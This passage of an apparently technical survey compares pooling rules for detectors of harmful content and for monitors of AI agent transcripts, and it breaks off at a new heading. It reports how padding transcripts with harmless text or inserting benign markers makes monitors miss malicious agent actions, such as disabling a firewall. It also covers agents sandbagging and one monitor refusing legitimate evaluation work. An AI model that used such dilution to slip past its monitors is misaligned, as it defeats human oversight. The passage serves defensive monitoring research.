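The trained networks didn't match the ideal. With 10,000 training bags, max, mean and attention pooling were all at least 0.04 of AUC below it. TransMIL was at least 0.03 below at every training size. The best method, which blends each instance with its neighbours, came within 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.022). When Harvey and colleagues set TransMIL's weights by hand, it nearly matched the ideal, so the main obstacle was training rather than the network's design.

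How much context helped also depended on how ambiguous each instance was. With 400 training bags, reducing the shift from 2 to 1 left even the best method about 0.1 below the ideal. With a shift of 4 or more, a single relevant value points to the right answer over 97% of the time, and every method except the mean came close to perfect. By analogy, a reader needs far more context to judge a series of slightly odd requests than to judge an unmistakable malicious command.

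Position alone can be informative. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, found that a rule that ignored the images and favoured the middle slices located disease in CT scans of the head, chest and abdomen better than existing methods with learned attention.

### Comparisons on conversations

The largest comparison on text favours reading turns together. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, 5,856 of them harmful (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*). One network encodes each turn as a vector. A second network processes the vectors in order, along with each turn's speaker, and can also draw on individual words. The researchers then removed parts of the second network.

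| How the detector combines turns | AUC | Harmful conversations caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares turns and looks back at words | 0.987 | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares turns only | 0.980 | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks back at words only | 0.967 | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the turn vectors | 0.960 | 75.6% | 4.6% |

Comparing turns accounts for most of the additional harmful conversations caught, and looking back at words mainly reduces false alarms. But these results don't isolate the effect of turn order, because the averaging version lacks the second network as well as the positions, and it also suffers from dilution. Hu and colleagues didn't test a max-pooling version or shuffled turns.

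They also follow the standard assumption in training, labeling a conversation harmful if any of the assistant's turns contains harmful content. But the detector is never given the assistant's final turn, so if that turn holds the only harmful content, the detector has to predict it from the earlier turns. Reading all the earlier turns can therefore help even when one span would have been enough to determine the label.

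For a language model without special training, more context made less difference. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, caught 36.2% of the harmful conversations when it read only the last four turns, with a false positive rate of 3.4%. When it examined the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote, it caught 37.0%, with a false positive rate of 3.2%.

In a small experiment on detecting deception by agents, reading transcripts in chunks worked better than reading them whole. GPT-4.1 mini checked 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens for *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability). It read each transcript either whole or in chunks of 20 messages, with the highest chunk score as the verdict. Of the cases missed by whole reading, reading in chunks caught about 93% of those in which an agent left a task partly unsolved, 86% of those in which it imitated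 a weaker model, and 45% of those in which it refused to work. Reading in chunks raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts.

Detection of sabotage improved little. Neither method caught any of the 53 transcripts labelled for the agent's reasoning about the task or the 17 in which it gave up. The chunks probably helped where the evidence lay within a few neighbouring turns. The experiment used one small, older model and a single alarm threshold, and most of the agents were following instructions to sandbag. A chunk of 20 messages also includes much context, so the result supports max pooling over windows more than judging turns alone. Language models read less well as texts get longer, but that is a separate matter from whether recognising the harm requires context.

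Self-contained insults are the easiest kind of harm to detect when a text is read in pieces. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters either one sentence at a time or a numbered list of sentences. One at a time, a Llama model caught 98% of toxic sentences, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. In lists it missed more toxic sentences, though in lists of 600 to 1,500 tokens the sentences it flagged could be more likely to be toxic. The researchers drew the sentences at random, so the rest of a list could not change what a sentence meant. Any benefit from the list probably came from giving the model other sentences for comparison.

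Context seemed to help detect harassment between acquaintances, but the evidence is thin. Lu and colleagues gave a language model the 50 messages before each target message. It found 24 of 40 harassing messages, with 109 false alarms among 7,485 harmless ones. A standard toxicity classifier that read each message alone found 13, with 135 false alarms, and an ensemble of 30 classifiers trained on public posts found 16, with 82 false alarms. However, the comparison changed the model as well as the context, and the researchers had refined their prompts on the same labelled messages. The toxicity classifier did worse when given whole conversations, probably because it was trained on short texts.

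Mental-health conversations are a counterexample to this view. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model scored each chatbot reply with only the user's preceding message as context. The average of these scores closely tracked the scores for full conversations. If a chatbot behaves in a risky manner in most of its replies, scoring each reply separately misses little. But a close match on average could still hide a few conversations in which an earlier turn changes the meaning of a later one, and the paper acknowledges that its turn scores can't measure that effect.

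A detector can score well on some benchmarks without reading the conversations. In CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 sessions, every conversation with gradually accumulating harm has three user turns and every other conversation has one. Mishra and colleagues point out that counting the turns gives an AUC of 1.0. They built a replacement in which every session has eight user turns and each harmful session is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Three language-model classifiers that read the full transcript still scored close to 1.0 on a paraphrased version, so the new benchmark can't rank good detectors either.

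A further test used 972 sessions with three user turns each, 750 of them harmful and written by people. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, a small learned model that tracks the conversation scored 0.919, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. Both guard models can read a whole conversation, so access to context does not explain the gap between them. The harmful and harmless sessions came from different collections, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising the subject or style of each collection.

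## How each rule behaves as documents get longer

Most texts in the comparisons so far were no more than a few thousand tokens long, while a coding agent's transcript can exceed 500,000. Some effects of that extra length can be predicted from the pooling rules without running an experiment.

### Error rates and weights from 10 to 10,000 spans

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless spans, and its mistakes are independent of each other. If one flagged span is enough to flag the document, the false positive rate for documents of n spans is

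1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each harmless span independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged by mistake, and one flagged span is enough to flag the document, the false positive rate for harmless documents is 1.0% at 10 spans, 9.5% at 100 and 63% at 1,000. Noisy-or has the same weakness, since 1,000 harmless spans scored at 0.001 each give a document score of 0.63. Requiring two flagged spans lowers the false positive rate to 0.5% at 100 spans, but it still reaches 26% at 1,000. A fixed minimum only postpones the problem, because the expected number of mistaken flags grows with the length of the document.

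Attention pooling has the opposite problem. If a harmful span's attention score is 5 higher than that of every other span, its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

The weight falls from 0.60 at 100 spans to 0.015 at 10,000.

| Spans | False positive rate, one flag needed | False positive rate, two flags needed | Weight of the harmful span, attention | Weight of the harmful span, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
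| 10 | 1.0% | 0.004% | 0.94 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.015 | 0.0001 |

This loss of weight can change the verdict from harmful to harmless. If the harmful span has a harm score of 10, every other span scores −2, and the alarm threshold is 0, the attention-weighted average is 5.2 at 100 spans and −0.4 at 1,000. It drops below the threshold at about 743 spans, and the alarm stops sounding. The same averaging shrinks the effect of a mistaken score, so attention should raise few false alarms on long documents.

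To keep half of the total weight, the harmful span needs a lead of log(n − 1), which is 4.6 at 100 spans and 9.2 at 10,000. The required lead grows slowly, so a network trained on long documents can learn it. Training on short documents does little to increase the lead beyond what those documents require.

An operator of a max-pooling detector can avoid the extra false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more harm. Suppose span scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless spans and 5 for harmful ones. To flag only 1% of harmless documents, the operator needs a threshold of 3.09 for documents with 10 spans, 4.26 for 1,000 and 5.20 for 100,000. A single harmful span then has a 97% chance of exceeding the threshold at 10 spans, 77% at 1,000 and 42% at 100,000. These misses come from the higher threshold, since extra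 text can't lower a document's maximum score.

Real spans aren't independent, which lowers the false positive rate of max pooling. If the detector always flagged either all or none of the spans in each run of ten, 1,000 spans would give it only 100 independent chances to make a mistake, and the false positive rate would be 9.5% instead of 63%.

Mistakes can also cluster by document. Suppose 1% of harmless documents are about virology, and the detector flags 10% of the spans in them but none in any other harmless document. The false-positive rate over all spans is still about 0.1%, yet the detector never flags more than 1% of harmless documents, however long they get. Virologists get all of these false positives, with the detector flagging 65% of their ten-span documents and nearly all of their longer ones.

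### Probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues compared pooling rules on far longer texts than the other probe studies did. Their probes used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts and conversations, none of them long: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

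Each long harmless prompt consisted of a real coding request surrounded by enough related public code to nearly fill Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks had a similar structure, with the harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also chose the alarm thresholds on validation data, which contained only short prompts. When choosing the thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

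| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
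| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Max of rolling means attention (selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the prompt | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the prompt | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Mean pooling worked on short prompts but almost never caught an attack in a long one. A 50-token request is one part in 18,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so its tokens would have to score 18,000 points above the rest to raise the mean by one point. With attention pooling, the request gets half the weight if its tokens' attention scores are only 9.8 higher than the others'. In a 500-token prompt, a gap of 2.2 is enough, and the attention probe had trained only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to its training cut its miss rate from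 87.88% to 1.34%. Attention pooling can therefore handle long prompts when it is trained on them.

In these results, attention raised no false alarms on long prompts. This contradicts one of the two reasons Kramár and colleagues give for replacing attention with MultiMax, that it "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts". Attention's misses fit their other reason, dilution.

MultiMax made the opposite error, flagging harmless prompts. With 20 heads, it caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts, so its perfect detection rate means little. With the default number of heads, the false positive rate was 7.76%. Each extra head adds another chance of a falsely high score. However, MultiMax results also varied widely between random starting points, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

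As a rough comparison, if a long prompt acted like m independent short prompts, the false positive rates in the table would imply an m of about 150 for MultiMax with 20 heads, 27 for the default version, 14 for the moving average and 2 for the selected probe. The long prompts were probably at least 90 times as long as the short ones, since even the short attacks were all under 10,000 tokens. For most of the probes, false alarms therefore grew much more slowly than independence would predict. The selected probe had the lowest m, probably because its windows smooth out stray tokens.

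The differences among the best probes are too small to rank them. Nearly all the published miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the selected probe's 3.03% probably represents seven missed prompts out of 231. Miss rates also depend on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds with missed attacks weighted a fifth as heavily, the selected probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of harmless long prompts. The attention probe still missed 92.21% of long attacks.

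The selected probe's advantage over attention seems to depend on text length. On nine sets of short texts about subjects such as ethics and the news, with a different language model, attention had a median AUC of 0.983 and the rolling version had 0.979. A developer whose training data resemble the traffic in length has little reason to prefer the rolling version.

### The cost of long training data, and cascades

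Training on long prompts solved the attention probe's problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A million-token prompt produces a million activation vectors, and the full set didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to write their own software to move data in and out efficiently during training. The weighted error over all the test sets was 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts and 2.64% for the selected probe, so a better pooling rule achieved nearly the same result with short training data alone.

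They also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and generated about 2,500 designs. The best one records the highest and lowest value of each feature over all tokens, which is a form of max pooling that the search was not given. This probe missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. This result is weaker evidence that short training data are enough, because the scores that guided the search included results on some long prompts.

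A *cascade* is a way to spend more computation on the difficult cases only. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for the probe's score f:

- If f ≤ τ₁, the prompt passes.
- If f ≥ τ₂, the detector flags it.
- If f lies between them, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model. The best combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed only some prompts on to Flash, had a lower error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts passed on as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Passing on more prompts than this combination did made the results worse, because wrong verdicts from Flash then replaced some of the probe's correct ones.

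The improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals of most of the combinations overlap. The researchers also compared cost and error by trying many thresholds on the test data, which slightly favours the cascade. A cascade can't repair dilution, because it can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe's score is uncertain enough for the prompt to be sent to the language model. A diluted prompt scores close to an ordinary harmless one, so its score is likely to fall below τ₁, and the language model then never receives it.

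### Detectors calibrated on short text

A detector can perform worse on longer inputs even if it doesn't pool anything. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) examined a detector that compares a language model's activations at the last token of a prompt with stored activations from 50 harmful and 50 harmless reference prompts. The 13 most similar stored activations then classify the prompt by vote. On a data set of harmful content, the detector's AUC, averaged over two language models, was 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for prompts of more than 1,000.

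All the reference prompts were short, and the activations at the last token change systematically as a prompt gets longer. A long prompt therefore doesn't closely resemble any reference, harmful or harmless. Using longer references for longer prompts raised the AUC from 0.554 to 0.722. Ronchetti then scored each prompt at every 256th token and averaged the two highest scores (top-k pooling with k = 2), which raised the AUC to 0.828.

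Ronchetti names dilution as one of the causes, but it probably played a smaller part here than in the Gemini study, because the harmful subject ran throughout these prompts. A separate text encoder that read only 256 tokens did about equally well on the first, middle and last pieces, with AUCs of 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808 when paired with one of the models. Long prompts that are harmful throughout can test whether a detector is calibrated for length, but they are a poor test of whether it can find one bad sentence among a thousand.

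### Language models that read the whole transcript

A language model that reads a transcript from beginning to end applies no explicit pooling rule and can use the order of events. Its accuracy may still depend on length. In a study by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones, but the smaller Flash Lite's miss rate rose from 11.37% on short attacks to 55.41% on long ones. The attacks were requests addressed to the model, which stand out from the code around them, and two of the three positions where they were placed were at the very beginning or end.

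In May 2026, Martin and Roger published a harder test, *Classifier Context Rot*, in which monitors looked for malicious actions by coding agents. These actions resemble the hundreds of harmless ones around them. One version of the test used the inserted command described at the start of the report. The other used MonitorBench transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, a subtler action than sending files to an unknown address. Martin and Roger lengthened these transcripts by joining them to harmless sessions. The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact.

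With 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before the MonitorBench transcript, the three models missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcript. Even the obvious inserted commands became much harder to detect, and no monitor caught all of them in the longer transcripts.

Detection was worst when the action was in the middle of the transcript. For a model without extended reasoning, adding 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it cut the detection rate to 5%. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less. More reasoning usually helped, though GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it on the lengthened MonitorBench transcripts, and Opus 4.6 did not use its larger reasoning allowance.

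Martin and Roger adjusted the instructions for each model to keep false alarms below about 2% on harmless transcripts, but they did not measure that rate precisely. Their comparisons of one model at different lengths are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models. They also tested only actions that take up a short stretch of the transcript. Harm spread over many steps, which is the main reason to read a whole transcript, could be even harder to detect.

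They tried three remedies:

- **Reminders.** They inserted a note after every tool call telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. This helped with the obvious commands but not with the firewall cases that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side.
- **Repeated checks.** They ran the monitor on the transcript as it stood after each action, so that every action was at some point the most recent one. More frequent checks caught more.
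- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts of up to 65,000 tokens with one-line attacks inserted. It became much better at finding inserted commands, but there was no statistically significant change on the lengthened MonitorBench transcripts. Training on invented logs of company spending, in which the model had to find breaches of an approval policy, helped slightly with the inserted commands and made the MonitorBench results worse.

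The fine-tuning results suggest that the model learned to notice commands that look out of place, which is a narrower skill than judging a long transcript. Checking a transcript repeatedly as it grows amounts to max pooling over its prefixes, so each check adds a chance of a false alarm. In a session of 500 actions and 500,000 tokens, checking the whole transcript so far after every action would also mean reading about 125 million tokens, so Martin and Roger considered checking only some of the actions.

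### Separating dilution from length

A longer transcript contains more text to process, and its harmful part is a smaller share of the whole. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) designed a test to separate these two effects. They inserted short harmful and harmless texts into Wikipedia passages to make documents of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models (language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe), two of them under both strict and loose settings.

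From the shortest documents to the longest, the share of harmful texts caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless texts passed fell by only 1.3 points. Dilution should produce this pattern, since a detector that misses the harmful part classifies the whole document as harmless. The drop varied widely between models. WildGuard caught 86% of harmful texts in the shortest documents and 0.09% in the longest, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard went from 84% to 69%. Some of the losses came from formatting errors, since the researchers counted misformatted answers as wrong, including 40% of WildGuard's answers on the longest documents.

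In a control test, the whole document consisted of copies of the harmful text, which made it longer without diluting the harm. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% in the Wikipedia passages. Dilution therefore seems to account for most of the loss in these models, although a text repeated hundreds of times is unusual in other ways too.

Chen and colleagues also measured attention inside six of the models, meaning the weights a language model assigns to earlier tokens as it processes text. These weights are computed with a softmax much like the one in attention pooling. At the position where the model gives its verdict, attention to the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as documents grew 128-fold. That is far more attention than an even spread would have given the harmful text, yet the models' detection rates still collapsed.

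Two interventions support the idea that dilution contributes to missed harm. When the researchers let the models attend only to the harmful text, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept the same amount of random surrounding text instead, detection fell to 24.0%, so shortening the input doesn't help by itself. Multiplying the attention on the harmful text by eight, in the parts of each model that best picked it out, raised detection by only 6.4 points, so weak attention in those parts is at most a partial explanation.

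Cutting the input into chunks improved the six models' average performance across five benchmarks by 22%. On the Wikipedia benchmark, chunking avoids most of the false alarms it usually causes. Chen and colleagues had discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of a set of guard models marked as unsafe, so the surrounding text was unlikely to be flagged. Ordinary documents haven't been filtered this way. If a guard model had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless chunk, independently of the others, it would flag 72% of harmless documents with 128 chunks.

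Dilution only partly explains why language models in general do worse on longer inputs. According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding dropped by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) also found that performance on deliberately simple tasks declined with length, often unevenly. Neither study concerns harm detection, but both suggest that a monitor could find the suspicious command in a long transcript and still misjudge it.

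### Share, position and explicitness

Ghorbanpour and Fraser varied the composition of the text more systematically, though on a smaller scale. They asked three open models to pick out the harmful sentences in numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. Harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of each list, and the researchers ran every setting 128 times with different sentences.

The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists grew. To isolate the effect of dilution, the researchers added harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. This lowered both the share of harmful sentences that the Llama model found and the share of its answers that were correct, and the other two models behaved similarly. The Llama model marked close to the true number of harmful sentences even when it marked the wrong ones, so it apparently estimated how much harm a list contained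 better than it located the harm.

Performance over both classes was most balanced when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. When half were harmful, the Llama model found even more of the harmful sentences but mislabelled more of the harmless ones. Explicit insults were easier to find than implied ones, which often contain no offensive word.

The Llama model did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the list and worst when they were in the last third. Martin and Roger's monitors instead did worst in the middle. The two studies used different models, lengths and tasks, so position effects found with one monitor may not hold for another.

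These results also don't translate directly into error rates for documents. Under the standard assumption, a detector needs to find only one of the harmful sentences. A 6,000-token list holds about 200 sentences, of which ten are harmful at the lowest share of harmful content. A model with a 30% chance of finding each one independently would find at least one in 97% of lists. It would still need to avoid marking sentences in harmless lists. If a transcript contains only one malicious command, the detector has to find that command.

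### Rising suspicion of harmless transcripts

Whole-transcript monitors can also fail by giving higher suspicion ratings to all transcripts, including harmless ones. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, as monitors of an agent that reads a user's email and pays her debts. Each harmful transcript had a nearly identical harmless partner. In some of the harmful transcripts, the agent paid an address one letter different from the correct one. In others, it split a forbidden payment into three smaller ones. Each model rated how suspicious each transcript was from 1 to 5.

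In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, monitors could rate the harmless version as more suspicious than the harmful one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average difference between the two ratings fell to nearly zero above 50,000 tokens. The researchers attribute this to overload and suggest that a model falls back on general suspicion when it can't keep track of the facts. Some monitors also declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to evaluate any of the split payments in transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

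Yang and colleagues then split the work into two steps. First, a model reads the transcript and writes a ledger of relevant facts, such as who was supposed to receive a payment and who received it. Second, a model judges the ledger without reading the transcript. In transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this raised the difference in ratings to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

The ledger had an advantage in this comparison because its first step had separate instructions for each kind of violation. The ordinary monitor had only a general description of suspicious behaviour, which even excluded actions taken without explicit authorisation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model what to look for. But with split payments, the ledger's neutral list of facts sometimes led the second model to judge the pattern innocent.

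### Differences between monitors

Successors to all three monitors that Martin and Roger tested have been released since May 2026, so the size of the decline in current frontier models is uncertain. Length was still a problem for some monitors in later studies, but those studies mostly covered smaller or specialised models, and the monitors differed too much for an average to be useful.

In *The Oversight Gap* (September 2026), seven monitors judged agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. When the transcripts contained nothing to distinguish the two classes, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, as expected. When the monitors had the information they needed, their average accuracy declined smoothly as transcripts grew, but no single monitor followed that curve. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short transcripts and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing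 in their results on short transcripts predicted the drop.

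## Whether harmless text can cancel a harmful span

Under the standard assumption, a harmful document stays harmful whatever else someone adds to it. If B is a document, A is some added text and S is the detector's score, a detector that follows this assumption must satisfy

S(B + A) ≥ S(B)

A pooling rule is *monotone* if adding spans can raise a document's score but never lower it. Max pooling and noisy-or are monotone, but averaging is not, because harmless spans dilute the effect of a harmful one. Some detectors can also learn to treat particular harmless text as evidence against harm, so adding a single span of it may cause a harmful document to be classified as harmless.

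### Learning from what is missing

Suppose that all the harmless coding sessions in a training set come from one company, whose files open with the same licence notice. The harmful sessions come from elsewhere and never contain it. A detector represents each span by two numbers, one for malicious commands and one for the notice. Attention pooling averages them over the session into m and b, and a final layer computes

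score = 1 + 4m − 4b

The detector raises an alarm if the score is above 0. Because the notice is so informative, training has given it an attention score of 2, while every other span has 0.

| Session | m | b | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary spans | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Three ordinary spans and a malicious command | 0.25 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| The same, plus one more ordinary span | 0.20 | 0 | 1.8 | Yes |
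| The same, but with the notice as the extra span | 0.09 | 0.65 | −1.2 | No |

Ordinary filler dilutes the harmful command, but no amount of it brings the score below 1. With just one copy of the notice, however, the detector classifies the session as harmless. It has learned to treat any session without the notice as harmful, so it also flags harmless work from any other company.

The fault lies in the final layer, which can give b a negative weight. Taking the entry-by-entry maximum instead of the average wouldn't fix this, since adding the notice would still lower the score from 5 to 1. But if the layers after the maximum can only add to the score, extra text can't lower it. Raff and Holt point to malware detectors that work this way, treating a file as benign by default and letting each feature count only towards a verdict of "malicious".

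### Three tests on artificial data

Raff and Holt wanted to know which published methods learn from absence. They built artificial data sets to serve as unit tests for learning algorithms. In software, a unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code does what it should.

In their data, each instance consists of 16 random numbers. Most instances are background, with numbers centred on 0 and a variance of 1. A positive bag also contains one to four positive instances, whose numbers either centre on 1 or have a variance of 3. The data also include a misleading marker instance, which is very easy to recognise because all its numbers are close to −10. During training, the marker appears in every negative bag and in no positive bag. In the test data, it appears in the positive bags instead.

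A method can fit the training data either by recognising positive instances or by calling every bag without the marker positive, but only recognising positive instances still works after the switch. A method fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test, because the rule it learned tends to rank positive test bags below negative ones.

Attention pooling, MI-Net, TransMIL and a graph neural network each had a training AUC of 1.000 and a test AUC of 0.000, and misclassified all 10,000 test bags. mi-Net, mi-SVM, MI-SVM and the newer CausalMIL network each had a test AUC of 1.000. Raff and Holt count a Hopfield network as another failure, but its training AUC was only 0.495, so it hadn't learned a rule that the switch could reverse.

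A later version of *Attention Is Not What You Need* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) explains why max pooling resists the trap. When a negative bag contains the marker, the marker affects the loss only if it has the highest score in the bag, and training then lowers its score until another instance scores higher. The network therefore can't use the marker as evidence for a negative label and has to find something that is present in positive bags.

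The marker is a perfect clue in training, which is rare in real data. The scores of 0.000 therefore prove that these designs can learn from the marker's absence, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

The other two tests concern the threshold assumption. In both, a bag is positive only if it contains two particular kinds of instance. The "two kinds" test again includes the marker, and each negative bag contains one of the two kinds. The "repetition" test has no marker, and its negative bags contain one or two instances of a single kind in training but 35 to 40 in testing. A method that counts suspicious instances without telling the two kinds apart will classify those negative test bags as positive.

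| Method | Marker test | Two kinds | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| mi-SVM | 1.000 | 0.818 | 0.054 |
| MI-SVM | 1.000 | 0.828 | 0.518 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| MI-Net | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph neural network | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |

*All figures are AUCs on the test data.*

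The ranking changes completely when the task is to recognise two kinds. Attention pooling got every bag wrong in the marker test but made no errors here, even though the same marker was present and could have misled it, so a network that can learn from absence doesn't always do so.

mi-Net went the other way, but the marker wasn't to blame, since removing it from the test bags made no difference. Both kinds of instance also occur in negative bags, so no score for single instances can capture the rule, and mi-Net overfitted its training data instead. Raff and Holt don't hold this against it, because its design is only meant for the standard assumption.

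Some of the passing results are misleading. Raff and Holt say mi-SVM and MI-SVM did well on two kinds of test because positive bags contained more of the relevant instances and so tended to have more extreme values. In the repetition test, where negative bags contained far more of these instances, mi-SVM's AUC fell to 0.054. MI-Net's AUC of 0.827 is also doubtful because the accuracy published beside it is 0.000, and a classifier that gets every bag wrong at a single threshold must have an AUC of 0.

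For these reasons, Raff and Holt warn that passing a test doesn't certify a method. One of the older support vector machines they tried deliberately ignores the standard assumption by giving every instance its bag's label, yet it still reached 0.998 in the marker test. Failing is more informative. The standard assumption is a special case of the threshold assumption, so a method that fails the marker test is invalid under both, whatever its other results.

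### CausalMIL and later models

CausalMIL comes from *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022). It summarises each instance in a few hidden numbers from which a second network can reconstruct the instance. The distribution of these numbers depends on the bag, which is meant to separate what makes an instance positive from background shared across the bag, such as the stain colour of a tissue slide. CausalMIL then scores the instances and takes the maximum, so it is one-way, meaning that harmless instances cannot cancel a harmful one. The paper lists the restriction to the standard assumption as a limitation, which fits CausalMIL's mediocre results in the other two tests.

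Liu and colleagues repeated the marker test with real images, using normal and cancerous lymph node slides from the Camelyon16 breast cancer collection. For training, they tinted a random 20% of the patches in normal slides green. For testing, they moved the tint to the cancerous slides. Five attention-based methods had a training AUC of 1.000 but test AUCs from 0.000 to 0.377, with 0.007 for the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues. CausalMIL scored 0.839, and FocusMIL, a simpler relative that Liu and colleagues developed, scored 0.852. The tint is as artificial as the original marker, but the experiment shows that the failures also occur with real images.

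*A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer model, VSA-MIL, which passed all three of the original tests. Its AUCs were 0.987 on the marker test, 0.873 on the two-kinds test and 0.915 on the repetition test. Raff and Holt, who designed the tests, co-authored the paper and helped design the model. VSA-MIL learns a set of "concept" vectors and compares every instance with each of them. For each concept it takes the best match in the bag, and the lowest of these best matches determines the bag's score. Adding an instance can't make a best match worse, so it can't lower the score.

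However, the pseudocode in the same paper reverses the two steps. It finds the best-matching concept for each instance and then takes the minimum over instances, which can fall when an instance is added. If the software follows the pseudocode, VSA-MIL lacks the guarantee its designers wanted, and the three passes don't rule this out.

One-way models often score lower on ordinary data. Dhrubo and colleagues compared two of them with DSMIL, which combines a max-pooled classifier with attention and had an AUC of 0.377 in the green-tint test.

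| Images | CausalMIL | VSA-MIL | DSMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes (Camelyon16) | 0.740 | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| Lung tumours | 0.954 | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| Mammograms | 0.701 | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| Brain tumours | 0.722 | 0.870 | 0.984 |
| Prostate tissue | 0.857 | 0.934 | 0.872 |
| Bleeding in the skull | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.960 |

*All figures are AUCs.*

DSMIL had the highest AUC on four of the six sets. Dhrubo and colleagues consider this an unfair advantage, because an unconstrained model can "cheat" with signals that may not hold outside the laboratory. They may be right, but an unconstrained model can also score higher by using real information about an instance's surroundings. Testing on data from the same source as the training data can't distinguish between these explanations.

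The guarantee doesn't always reduce performance much. On Camelyon16, Liu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.860 for FocusMIL and 0.862 for the best attention-based method. With better image features, the figures were 0.973 and 0.974. On lung tumours, TransMIL scored 0.950, while FocusMIL scored 0.936 with mean pooling at test time and 0.919 with max pooling. But that task is to tell two types of lung cancer apart, and neither type is a natural default the way "healthy" or "harmless" is.

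### Whether context may excuse a passage

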